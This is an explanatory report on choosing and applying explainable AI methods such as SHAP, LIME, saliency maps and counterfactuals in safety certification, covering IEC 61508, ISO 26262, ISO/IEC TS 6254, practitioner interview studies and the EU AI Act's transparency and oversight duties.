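# Choosing and applying explainable AI methods in safety certification

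## What does a certifier check, and what do explanation methods produce?

Safety certification is the procedure by which an independent body confirms that a product meets a safety standard or regulation. Aircraft functions, cars, industrial machinery and medical devices all go through some version of it before people may use them. Explainable AI (XAI) is a collection of techniques, also called explanation methods, that produce human-readable information about why a machine-learning model gives its outputs. The two fields developed separately, but XAI is now relevant to certification because manufacturers want to build trained models into products that need approval, and a trained model usually contains no written rule that a reviewer could read to find the reason for a decision.

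In every certification, the applicant is the manufacturer or developer who seeks approval and supplies the evidence. The assessor is the independent person or body that checks this evidence against a standard or rule.

### From hazard to certificate

In Europe, for example, the Machinery Directive sets minimum health and safety requirements for machinery, and harmonised standards turn these into specific engineering requirements. Where safety depends on electronics or software, the relevant standard is most likely IEC 61508 or a related standard for a single industry, such as ISO 26262 for cars. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) describe these rules in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, as background to their interviews with 15 specialists in AI and certification.

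The applicant first identifies situations that could injure or kill someone, then assesses how dangerous each one is. For the most dangerous situations, the applicant must use further methods against systematic errors, which are mistakes in specification or design that every copy of the product shares. For random faults, such as a component that wears out early, the applicant must show by calculation that the probability of failure stays under a permitted maximum. The applicant documents this work, and an independent body checks whether the applicant has met the standard's requirements.

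IEC 61508 is the parent standard for functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing, and this safety function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. The valve's required action comes from a hazard analysis, and its required reliability from a risk assessment. The required risk reduction places the function in one of four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers reductions of 10 to 100 times, level 2 goes up to 1,000, and level 4 reaches 100,000.

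IEC traces the idea of integrity levels to the importance of systematic failures, even though these figures look like hardware statistics. It cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, of which 44% were caused primarily by the specification and another 15% by design and implementation. Testing can't measure a wear-out rate for a wrong specification, so the standards also regulate how people work, and assessors examine plans, reviews and records as well as the product. The second edition of IEC 61508 remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page puts the third in early 2027.

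ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles. Under Part 2 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers first describe the item, for example a braking function, including its boundaries and known hazards. They rate each hazardous event by how likely people are to be exposed to it, how well those people could control it and how severe the harm would be. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. The engineers then write safety goals, and the detailed requirements that follow from a goal normally inherit its level. They design, build and test against those requirements and file the results as "work products".

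Tables in the standard list methods for an activity and mark each one as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each level. An applicant may replace a listed method with an unlisted one, but must explain why the replacement satisfies the requirement. An applicant could therefore propose an explanation method that no table mentions.

ISO's Part 1 vocabulary distinguishes an audit, which examines the process people followed, from an assessment, which examines whether a characteristic of the product achieves the objectives of the standard. It is less clear how deep the check goes in practice. Two experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues said that certifiers have so far checked whether evidence conforms to the standard, and that no process exists for finding out whether the evidence is correct. This may be unfair to thorough assessors, but it points to a real difficulty for XAI, because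 a developer can in good faith submit an explanation that misdescribes the model.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and does not address nominal performance. It therefore also leaves out failures typical of machine learning, such as a camera model overlooking a pedestrian while every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers these failures.

### The safety case

In many industries the applicant presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), also says the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and should show, among other things, that the safety requirements are the right ones and that competent people did the work. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice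 to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the bridge from what people know or assume to the claim. Hawkins uses an insulin pump as a worked example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and attached notes identify the pump, define routine use, and explain that "adequately" means risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The argument then makes separate claims about the hazards of dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection. Each claim is split into narrower ones until a test result or an analysis can support them directly.

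If a trained model set the dose in an insulin pump, an explanation of the model could serve as evidence for a low-level claim, such as that the dose depends on the glucose reading and not on a sensor artefact. The applicant would still have to argue why the explanation supports that claim.

A safety case can also be worthless. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins attributes this kind of failure partly to confirmation bias, because people who presume that a system is safe look for material that agrees with them.

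### Two testing assumptions that trained models break

Nobody can test a program on every possible input, so testers divide the inputs into classes and assume that a result for one member holds for the whole class. This assumption, called the uniformity hypothesis, is often reasonable. If the pressure valve's code compares the reading with 2.6 bar and opens the valve at or above that value, tests at 1 bar and 1.5 bar exercise the same branch. A few tests on either side of the threshold, and one on it, cover the logic. In Bernot, Gaudel and Marre's (1991) formal theory of testing, a finite set of tests can guarantee a correct program only if such hypotheses hold.

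A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no separate branch for "pedestrian in light rain", and nothing guarantees that it treats all photographs of that kind alike. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, cite work in which researchers made image recognition systems report arbitrary results by making minor changes to the picture. Testing on a large representative sample can still estimate how often the model errs, but a correct result on one input no longer justifies assuming that the model will handle similar inputs correctly.

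Testers of ordinary software also rely on the competent programmer hypothesis. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assumed that a programmer understands the task well and writes a program that is either correct or "close" to a correct one. Mutation testing depends on this assumption. It evaluates a set of tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct real bugs from chains of such faults. They concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true for ordinary code, though reconstructing real bugs requires some kinds of fault that mutation testing doesn't usually plant.

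One of the certification experts in the study by Fresz and colleagues related the hypothesis more closely to safety, saying that software from a competent programmer does not fail in completely unpredictable ways, because such a programmer avoids errors like buffer overflows, whose effects look random. This claim is stronger than the original, because a program that differs from the correct one by a single character can still fail unpredictably. But both versions assume a programmer who understood the task, and it is hard to say who that would be for a trained model.

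Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, treat the training algorithm as the programmer. A data scientist writes the set-up, and an optimisation routine in a software library then produces the program that runs. Important mistakes need not be small coding errors. Biased training data can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single data point reveals the bias. "Close to the correct version" also loses its meaning, because developers deliberately avoid a perfect fit to the training data, and a perfect score on the test data would not guarantee that the model behaves as people intend. Training the same model twice on the same data can also produce different weights and outputs.

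Lee and colleagues conclude that safety-case arguments that rely on tracing behaviour through well-understood components do not fully apply to large neural networks. Explanation methods attract interest in certification because they might restore some of that understanding. How much they restore depends first on what they compute.

### Numbers for features: SHAP and LIME

Most explanation methods are post hoc, which means they are run as a separate procedure on a model that has already been trained without regard to readability. The most common kind is feature attribution, which takes the trained model, one input and usually some reference data, and gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. SHAP, a widely used example that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, defines these shares using cooperative game theory.

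Imagine a set N of n players who earn a joint payoff, and let v(S) be what a group S would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the value player i adds by joining S. The fraction is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The Shapley value is therefore the value player i adds, averaged over all joining orders.

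In SHAP, the players are features. Usually, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest take values from the reference data. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the reference data.

A linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, makes the sum collapse. When feature i joins a group, its actual value replaces its average, and the expected output changes by the same amount whichever features have joined already. Averaging identical amounts changes nothing, so

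$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

An invented model predicts a car's stopping distance in metres as 5 + 0.6 × speed + 10 × load, with speed in km/h and load in tonnes. In the reference data the average speed is 50 and the average load is 0.3, so the average prediction is 38 metres. The model predicts 49 metres for a car travelling at 70 km/h with a load of 0.2 tonnes. The closed form gives speed a share of 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 12 metres and load a share of 10 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −1 metre. The long formula gives the same shares, because speed adds 12 metres whether it joins first (from 38 to 50) or after load (from 37 to 49), and load takes away 1 metre in either order. The two shares sum to 11 metres, the difference between this prediction and the average.

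The closed form holds because the averaging ignores any link between the features. If heavily loaded cars tended to drive slowly, and v(S) used the average load of cars at 70 km/h instead of the average over all cars, the shares would be different. Nonlinear models usually have no closed form, and the number of groups doubles with every added feature. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that exact computation is NP-hard even for logistic regression, so software often approximates the shares.

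LIME creates many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to these pairs, giving more weight to copies near the original. The coefficients of this local surrogate model are the explanation. For the stopping-distance model they would be close to 0.6 and 10, because LIME estimates how the output responds to each feature near the input, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. Both sets of numbers are called feature attributions, so an assessor who does not know that they are defined differently could mistake the difference for a disagreement. A related method, Anchors, returns an if-then rule such that inputs satisfying the rule nearly always receive the same prediction.

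### Heat maps, alternatives and concepts

For images, a feature attribution is a saliency map, which is a heat map over the pixels of one picture, computed using the model. Some techniques calculate how strongly the output would respond to a change in each pixel, and others cover parts of the picture and record how the prediction changes. A bright patch on a stop sign doesn't show whether the shape, the colour or the lettering mattered. Sheh and Monteath classify such maps as "attribute identity" explanations, which show which inputs the model used but not how it used them. They also give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heat map would mark the relevant part of the turtle, but the people in charge would also want to know what in the training data led to the error, since that suggests where else it will occur.

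Counterfactual explanation methods search for a small change to an input that would make the model produce a desired outcome, and return the changed input. If the car in the example triggers a warning at any predicted distance above 45 metres, one counterfactual is that it would have triggered no warning at 63 km/h with the same load. Avoiding the warning by changing only the load would require a load of minus 0.2 tonnes, so a usable method has to exclude impossible inputs. Fresz and colleagues note that these explanations are designed to disclose little about the model. They give a person refused a loan enough information to contest the decision or adapt, without letting anyone reconstruct the model.

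Concept-based explanations use familiar terms, such as "striped" or "square-shaped", and are meant to be less ambiguous than heat maps. In the best-known version, the analyst supplies example pictures of a concept, finds the pattern they produce inside the network, and calculates a score for how strongly that pattern shifts the output towards a given class. This version covers only the concepts the analyst supplies, but others search for concepts automatically.

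### Reading the model itself

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's weights and internal activations to try to identify circuits, small groups of connected units that carry out a recognisable step of the computation. This gives them a partial account of how the network works, which they can check by disabling or altering those units.

An inherently interpretable model needs no second procedure to explain it. In a short decision tree, the path from the root to a leaf, including its thresholds, is the reason for the decision. Sheh and Monteath call such explanations introspective, because they come from the process that made the decision. They add the qualification that a printout of all the weights of a neural network is complete and exact but useless to a human reader. A tree with thousands of leaves has the same problem. Hybrid models, such as networks trained to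 follow rules written by experts, fall between interpretable and opaque ones. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Garouani and colleagues report that some see a general trade-off, while others consider it uncommon in practice.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) includes two further outputs that matter for road vehicles. One is a structural causal model, a directed graph with equations for how each variable depends on its causes. The other is a written explanation that some driving models produce with each action, with fixed fields for the action, its target and the reason.

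### One output or the whole model

A local explanation concerns a single output, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. LIME, Anchors, saliency maps and counterfactuals are local. SHAP values are also local, but analysts often combine them over a data set to rank the features globally. In the linear example, the signed shares of speed average to zero over the reference data because fast and slow cars cancel out, and the same is true of load. Analysts therefore usually average the absolute values, which shows that speed matters but not in which direction. A decision tree provides both kinds of explanation, since a single path explains one decision and the entire tree explains the model.

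A safety claim normally covers every situation in which the product may operate, while a local explanation covers only one. A post hoc explanation may also hold only near a particular decision or in some region of the inputs, and Sheh and Monteath point out that in general the only way to learn where it departs from the model is to probe more inputs. To get from a set of local explanations to a claim about the whole operating range, an applicant must therefore assume something about how the model behaves on untested inputs. This assumption is much like the uniformity hypothesis, which the model had already put in doubt.

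## How do practitioners choose a method, and what general guidance exists?

There is little evidence about how applicants for certification choose a method to explain a trained model. The best source is the interview study by Fresz and colleagues, who asked 15 specialists how they use explanation methods and what these methods could contribute to certification.

### Fifteen interviews

The team held the interviews by video call between January and March 2024, ten in German and five in English. To limit cultural differences, they spoke only to people who come from or live in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They used purposive sampling, choosing people for their knowledge rather than at random, and found candidates through their own professional networks. They accepted a current project or a publication on AI certification or XAI as proof of knowledge. They interviewed 17 people and dropped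 two who turned out to lack expertise in one of the fields, leaving 15.

They rated the expertise of each of the 15 remaining people from 0 to 4. Six had the top rating for certification, and five had the top rating for XAI, which meant actively researching XAI methods. Only one person had the top rating in both.

Each interview covered the person's job, their use of AI and XAI, XAI's role in certification, their hopes for the future and any other remarks. Two coders analysed the transcripts inductively, drawing their categories from what people had said. They coded three transcripts, compared notes in a workshop, coded the rest and settled ambiguous passages in a final workshop. They don't report how often they agreed before these discussions.

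### Choosing a method one doubts

All 15 interviewees considered transparency important, as expected, since the team chose them for their work on it. Yet most companies had not made explanation methods a normal part of development, partly because clients who commission an AI project often don't see enough value in explanations to pay for them. People who did use XAI had aims such as finding errors, satisfying a regulator or customer, improving a project's public image, or explaining a model to another department.

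The interviewees had tried many methods, from decision trees and other readable models to concept-based explanations, SHAP and LIME. Fresz and colleagues found no shared framework for judging whether a method had worked. Without one, interviewees tended to choose methods that were easy to implement and gave accessible output. SHAP was a common choice because it is open source and easy to run, even though the interviewees knew the published criticisms and doubted its reliability. Those criticisms include a demonstration that a dishonest developer can build a model for which both SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations.

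Choosing a method for convenience can be reasonable when a developer is looking for bugs. The developer can follow up each lead, so a convenient method that is sometimes wrong may still save time. But convenience is a poor reason to submit the same numbers to an assessor, who usually can't follow up every lead and may have to accept the explanation as it stands.

A newer survey suggests that the habit is widespread. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who had used post hoc methods why they had picked their method. Ease of implementation or good documentation was cited by 53%, popularity by 47% and rigorous research by only 29% (respondents could give several reasons). Feature attribution was the most common class of method, at 71%, but its users named 16 different techniques. Eight of the 34 had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful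 to the model or had assumed they were. Nine further respondents used only inherently interpretable models, and six of them cited rigorous research as a reason.

These numbers are small, and most respondents were academics. Only three of the 34 gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey provides little evidence about applicants in particular. Still, its results make it unlikely that choosing SHAP for convenience is peculiar to one German-speaking network.

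Practitioners get little help from the research literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, while 11% included a study with human users. Researchers have a much stronger incentive to propose new methods than to compare existing ones.

### Where the interviewees saw potential

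Fresz and colleagues sorted the main statements into areas of high and low potential.

| Area | High potential | Low potential |
|---|---|---|
| XAI in general | Communication between AI experts and domain experts; clear guidance on when to use which method | Explaining to lay users; explaining where the underlying processes are too complex or poorly understood |
| XAI in certification and safe AI | Plausibility checks by developers; discovery of bias and errors; better understanding of the data | Assurances that an AI system is safe |
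| Future of XAI | More attention to users' needs; new types such as concept-based and mechanistic explanations; uncertainty estimates | A comprehensive measure of transparency or explainability |
| Future of AI certification | XAI as an additional asset; formal verification of safety-relevant properties; new AI designs | XAI as a complete answer |

Guidance on when to use which method appears under "high potential" because the interviewees wanted it and did not have it, although it is not itself a use of XAI.

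The table is based on projects that people had worked on. In one, an explanation method revealed clusters in the data that nobody had noticed, and the domain experts found them sensible. In others, explanation methods exposed errors in an image model and a bias in a text model. One interviewee used SHAP to communicate within the company and said that this works if the people involved have enough experience with it.

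Interviewees also described specific failures. One project failed because its users found the explanations too complex, although the same interviewee had succeeded elsewhere by adding context. Counterfactuals failed in a case where too many of the inputs were sensitive attributes or impossible to change, which left few useful changes to suggest. Two interviewees had trouble with time series, and one of them found that the methods did not pick up features in the frequency domain. For instance, a hum at a certain pitch extends over a whole recording, so a method that scores individual moments can't locate it at any one of them. This limitation is relevant to applicants whose products monitor vibration or heartbeats.

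### Two views of certification

The interviewees fell into roughly two camps. The first expected XAI to have a minor influence on certification. They pointed out that regulators have other instruments, such as minimum requirements for measured performance. Some also believed that explanations of a complex model can't be robust and complete without becoming too complicated to use. One interviewee wanted guarantees before XAI could be relevant. Another thought that XAI would not really help and that developers should use readable models instead.

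The other camp held that XAI belongs in certification alongside testing and formal verification, and expected explanations to supply a small piece of the evidence. Many of its members had used the methods successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds some defects early is useful even if nobody can score its quality. They wanted human inspectors to stay in charge.

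According to an appendix, eight of the fifteen people interviewed expected medium impact, three low to medium, three low, and one medium to high. All five active XAI researchers were among the nine who expected medium impact or more. They may know better what the methods can do, or they may favor their own subject, and fifteen interviews can't show which.

Both camps wanted clearer rules. Many interviewees called for definite requirements, such as specific metrics, because companies otherwise lack the resources and information to show that they comply. But the interviewees also agreed almost unanimously that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies, which conflicts with the request for metrics. More modest guidance could avoid this conflict by stating which method suits which question and what an applicant should record about it, without scoring the result.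 One interviewee made a similar request, asking that people document the assumptions behind an AI model and its explanations.

Two interviewees doubted that standards bodies are the right place to settle the matter, because they saw explainability as more a societal question than a technical one. One added that committee members are often too busy to keep up with a field as current as XAI.

The study is good evidence that these opinions and failures exist, but its sample makes it weak evidence of how common they are. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similarly informed people would have added nothing, since the main opinions had converged. I would not rely on that argument, because people in the same professional networks are likely to agree anyway. The researchers also withheld the interviewees' employers and industries to protect their identities, so readers can't tell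 whether any of them had ever worked on a certified aircraft function or medical device.

### Two industry studies from the SAIA symposium

In autumn 2024, researchers and people who test, inspect and certify products met in Cologne for the *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments, SAIA 2024* (2025). *AI Certification*, presented there by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber of the interview team, summarised two German studies. One was the team's own interview study, so the summary doesn't count as independent support for it.

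In the other study, researchers worked with companies in car making, finance and food manufacturing, interviewed developers and certification experts, and produced a framework for documenting an AI application in four development steps. Their partners treated an existing German guideline, the AI Assessment Catalogue, as the de facto standard but found it hard to use. It is about 160 pages long, serves mainly for a final assessment and offers little support during development, and people were unsure whether following it would satisfy the EU's AI Act. They wanted future standards to name specific tools, give instructions they could act on and clearly define performance thresholds.

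Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude from both studies that AI certification will rest mainly on analysis of the development process, which fits the tradition of IEC 61508. Explanations would then go in the certification file as records of what developers checked and what they changed as a result.

The proceedings edited by Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025) contain two more examples of how industry is approaching the problem. The German company IABG presented safeAI-kit, a toolbox with separate modules for performance, robustness, data, explainability and uncertainty. Its design matches the view that explanation is one check among several. Another project set out to examine about 30,000 German standards for "AI readiness", meaning whether they meet the conditions for an AI system to operate securely and as intended.

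### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 offers

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability for machine-learning models and AI systems. It describes the available approaches, the objectives they suit, and what to consider when selecting and applying them. It sets no threshold for acceptance, so an applicant can't use it to prove that an explanation is good enough.

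ISO/IEC define an explanation as a rationale or a justification expressed in a form that humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian because of a reflective jacket. "There is a human figure at the kerb" could be a justification for the report, and therefore an explanation, even though the figure's shape had no influence. An assessor who finds an "explanation" in an applicant's file should therefore check whether it is a rationale or a justification.

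Clauses 6 to 9 of the specification, taken in order, amount to a selection procedure:

1. **Objective.** Clause 6 covers ten kinds of stakeholder, among them developers, users, evaluators, auditors and the people whom a decision affects. A developer can alter the system and so benefits from details of its inner workings. A loan applicant benefits more from factors that they can understand and control, and ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for such a person may put comprehension ahead of faithfulness.
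2. **Life-cycle stage.** Clause 7 runs from inception through development, verification, deployment and monitoring to retirement. For verification and validation it separates two tasks: evaluating the explanation component itself, and using explanations to evaluate the system.
3. **Properties of the explanation.** Clause 8 begins with what the audience needs, including its level of expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information.
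4. **Form.** The options are numbers, visuals, text, structured output, examples and interactive tools.
5. **Technical approach.** The four families are empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and designs whose architecture or task makes the system easier to explain.
6. **Constraints.** These concern how generally a method applies, what transparency it requires and what kind of display it needs.
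7. **Candidate methods.** Clause 9 is a catalogue of methods, which ISO/IEC call non-exhaustive.
8. **Limitations.** Annex C covers concerns. In the March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC listed confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and information overload.

The catalogue covers more than most people think of as XAI, including error analysis, fine-grained evaluation and ablation (removing something and measuring the effect). A team that follows the procedure may end up with a well-designed table of error rates and no SHAP values. This could be the document's most useful effect, because many people choose SHAP before they know what they need it for.

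### One pedestrian detector, two examiners

The procedure can lead to different methods for the same model. In an invented example, a camera-based neural network detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake and misses 300 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set. A developer wants to find the fault. Later, an auditor has to check the applicant's claim that the repaired detector responds to people and not to an accidental cue.

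| Step | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out why the detector misses people | Check a claim about what the detector responds to |
| Life-cycle stage | Design and development | Verification and validation |
| Properties | Technical detail about a group of failures | Coverage of the whole operating range |
| Form | Error rates and heat maps | Numbers to compare with a criterion, plus example pictures |
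| Technical approach | Empirical analysis, then post hoc methods | Empirical analysis, with post hoc methods as illustration |
| Constraints | Full access to the model and data | Possibly access to outputs only |
| Candidate methods | Error analysis, saliency maps, edited pictures | Purpose-built test sets, edited pictures |
| Main limitation | Over-interpretation of a heat map | Confirmation bias and persuasive pictures |

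The developer starts by splitting the errors by condition. Of the 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 appear at dusk, and 120 of the 300 misses occur then. The miss rate is therefore 12% at dusk and 2% otherwise. This split locates the fault without any post hoc method, but doesn't explain it.

Next she computes saliency maps for 200 people whom the detector did find at dusk. Many of the maps are brightest on reflective strips. She suspects that the detector relies on the strips, so she edits them out of the 200 pictures. The detector now finds only 110 of the people. As a control, she erases patches of the same size elsewhere on the clothing, and the detector still finds 190. The strips clearly matter, so she adds dusk pictures of people in plain clothes to the training data and retrains the model. If the saliency maps had misled her, the editing test would have exposed the mistake, and she would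 have lost perhaps a day's work.

The auditor, by contrast, receives 200 new heat maps in the applicant's file, none of which is bright on a reflective strip. These maps don't support a claim about rain, glare, night driving or people in wheelchairs, however convincing they look. The developer chose the pictures, all of which show dusk, and she knew which cue she hoped not to see. An editing test would be better evidence if the auditor selected new pictures from every condition in which the car may operate. This test works even if the auditor can see only the detector's outputs.

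Suppose the detector finds the people in 1,000 such pictures but misses 15 of them after the auditor removes the reflective material. TS 6254 can't be used to decide whether 15 misses are acceptable. The limit has to come from the hazard analysis and the safety requirements for the brake. Road-safety standards further narrow the choice of method, because the type of output an applicant needs can differ from clause to clause.

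The procedure also assumes that people can state their objective, and this may be the hardest step. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) describes the design of a study at Daimler Truck on requirements engineering (RE), the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do. Practitioners with at least two years of experience with AI projects thought aloud as they elicited, specified and validated explainability requirements for a real case, a side-guard assistance feature that EU and UN rules require. The researchers plan to derive a framework from the recordings and then test it in focus groups.

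### Ranking methods by score

Practitioners can use TS 6254 to narrow down their options, but not to select a single method. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents a tool that selects one. Its developers, at the Technical University of Košice, took an existing list of 249 post hoc methods and kept the 113 that have source code. The user first filters these by technical properties, such as the type of data and whether the explanation should be local or global.

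For the remaining candidates, the user supplies a table of scores on chosen metrics, such as faithfulness, stability and speed. The user also sets a weight for each metric, either by rating it directly, by comparing the metrics in pairs, or by calculating the weights from the scores with a formula called CRITIC. The tool then ranks the candidates using ten different techniques and combines the ten rankings with a Borda count. In each ranking of n candidates, first place gets n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place none. With three candidates and ten techniques, the highest possible total is 20.

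The developers tried the tool on three cases, and each shows a weakness in using it for safety work. In the first, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated explanations of a model that detects hateful images. LIME scored 20 points, SHAP 10 and Grad-CAM, a saliency method, 0. Trustworthiness had the largest weight, 0.476, and the questionnaire measured it by whether the explanation gave people more confidence in the model's decision. No metric measured faithfulness, so a persuasive but false explanation could have scored highest.

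The second case concerned a model that predicts diabetes. A version of SHAP for tree-based models ranked first with 19 points. CRITIC gives more weight to metrics on which the candidates differ, so metrics on which they all scored the same got a weight of zero. That makes sense for ranking, but if every candidate were equally unfaithful, faithfulness would also get a weight of zero and the tool would still rank one of them first.

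The third case compared four candidate methods for explaining a credit model, using 23 metrics. SHAP scored highest, with 29 of 30 points, and LIME came second with 20. The developers then ran 200 rankings with varied weights. LIME came first in 81.5% of them and SHAP in 15%, so the developers concluded that LIME was the more robust choice.

The percentages overstate how robust that conclusion is. To vary the weights, the developers added the same amount, between −0.4 and +0.4, to every weight and rescaled the results. With 23 metrics, the average weight is about 0.04, so adding 0.4 to each makes them almost equal. In the published tables, the largest weight falls from roughly 0.10 to 0.05. Subtracting 0.4 also leaves the weights nearly equal, but the metric that was heaviest becomes the lightest. The test mostly shows that LIME does well when all 23 metrics count about the same.

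The tool's main value to an applicant is probably the record it leaves. ISO 26262 requires a rationale when someone replaces a listed method with an unlisted one, and a table of candidates, scores and weights is a better rationale than popularity. A safer process would first require a minimum level of faithfulness and then rank only the methods that reach it, because in a weighted sum, one of the ten techniques, high speed can compensate for low faithfulness. An assessor should also ask when the applicant fixed the weights, because someone who sees the scores first can choose weights that favour a preferred method.

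There are also simpler selection tools, such as eXplego, which recommends one of 13 methods after the user answers two to five questions. All 13 are for tabular data, so eXplego would not help with the pedestrian detector.

### Starting from the people involved

Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI*, start with what impact the application has and who will receive the explanation, rather than with scores. They map the answers to six desirable properties. Faithfulness applies in every case. The others are robustness to small changes in the input, intuitiveness for lay users, verifiability against expert knowledge, actionability (whether the explanation suggests something to do) and scalability to large models.

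A person subject to a decision mainly wants to know how to change it, so the explanation should be intuitive and actionable. An auditor checking compliance needs verifiability and scalability. The application adds its own priorities, which for safety-critical systems are robustness and verifiability.

In a worked example from Němeček and colleagues, a school considers software that watches students through a camera and estimates whether they are cheating. Explanations need to be intuitive because the software is used for surveillance. They also need to be robust and verifiable because the school wants to compare the software's decisions with its own experience. If the software is a single neural network, saliency maps may be the only practical option. If the developer has not yet settled on a model, Němeček and colleagues suggest a two-stage design that first extracts facial features and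 then uses them to detect cheating. Counterfactual explanations would suit the second stage. The choice of explanation can therefore influence the choice of model if it is considered early enough.

An explanation that matches expert knowledge is easy to verify, but it may match because the method produces plausible images regardless of what the model does. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, comparing explanations with expert knowledge was the most common way to judge their correctness (44%).

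For the pedestrian detector, this framework leads to much the same advice as TS 6254. The auditor should look for faithfulness, robustness, verifiability and scalability, while the developer needs explanations that suggest how to improve the model. The framework fits the affected person less well. A loan applicant can read an explanation and apply again, but a pedestrian cannot act on an intuitive explanation of why the car failed to brake. Pedestrians depend on the auditor to examine the explanation before the car is on the road. For that purpose, a faithful explanation that only an engineer can follow is better than a simple one that may be wrong.

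## What do the EU AI Act and medical regulators require?

TS 6254 is voluntary, but an applicant who sells in the European Union must comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act's main duties on explanation concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification or credit scoring. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own approval laws, so these duties don't directly bind the maker of a pedestrian detector.

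The Act calls the applicant the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". As a running example, suppose a company sells software that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### What deployers must be able to interpret

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the central duty is to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its measured accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the known risks and the measures for human oversight. "Where applicable", the instructions must also cover two items that come close to XAI: the system's technical capability to provide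 information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output.

Article 13 lists explaining and interpreting separately, so lawmakers probably meant different things by them, though it defines neither. Suppose the sepsis software shows a score of 0.8. A nurse can interpret it with just a table of test results showing that about 80 of 100 past patients with this score developed sepsis within a day. An explanation would tell her why this patient scored 0.8, for instance because of a fast breathing rate.

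The general duty uses the word "interpret", so a provider could argue that a well-documented score satisfies it. The opposing argument is that a nurse can't use a score appropriately if she has no way to notice that it depends on a faulty sensor. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no court has ruled on this.

"Where applicable" is also ambiguous. It could mean "if the system has such a capability", in which case a provider who never built an explanation function has nothing to report, or "if the use calls for it", which would put some pressure on the provider to build one. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a set of engineering notes on the Act, lists explainability techniques as a direct source for both items. It presents them as practices that can help a provider comply, not as requirements.

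### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
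- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Interpretation tools are mentioned once, as an example of what overseers might take into account if available. A provider may build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of the sepsis software could build in a panel showing the main contributing measurements and identify nurse training as a measure for the hospital to carry out.

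The duties on interpretation and automation bias can conflict, because a neat explanation may make a wrong alarm more convincing. Trials with clinicians have examined this problem. A provider who adds an explanation panel to meet the interpretation duty should therefore check that it hasn't made the automation bias duty harder to meet.

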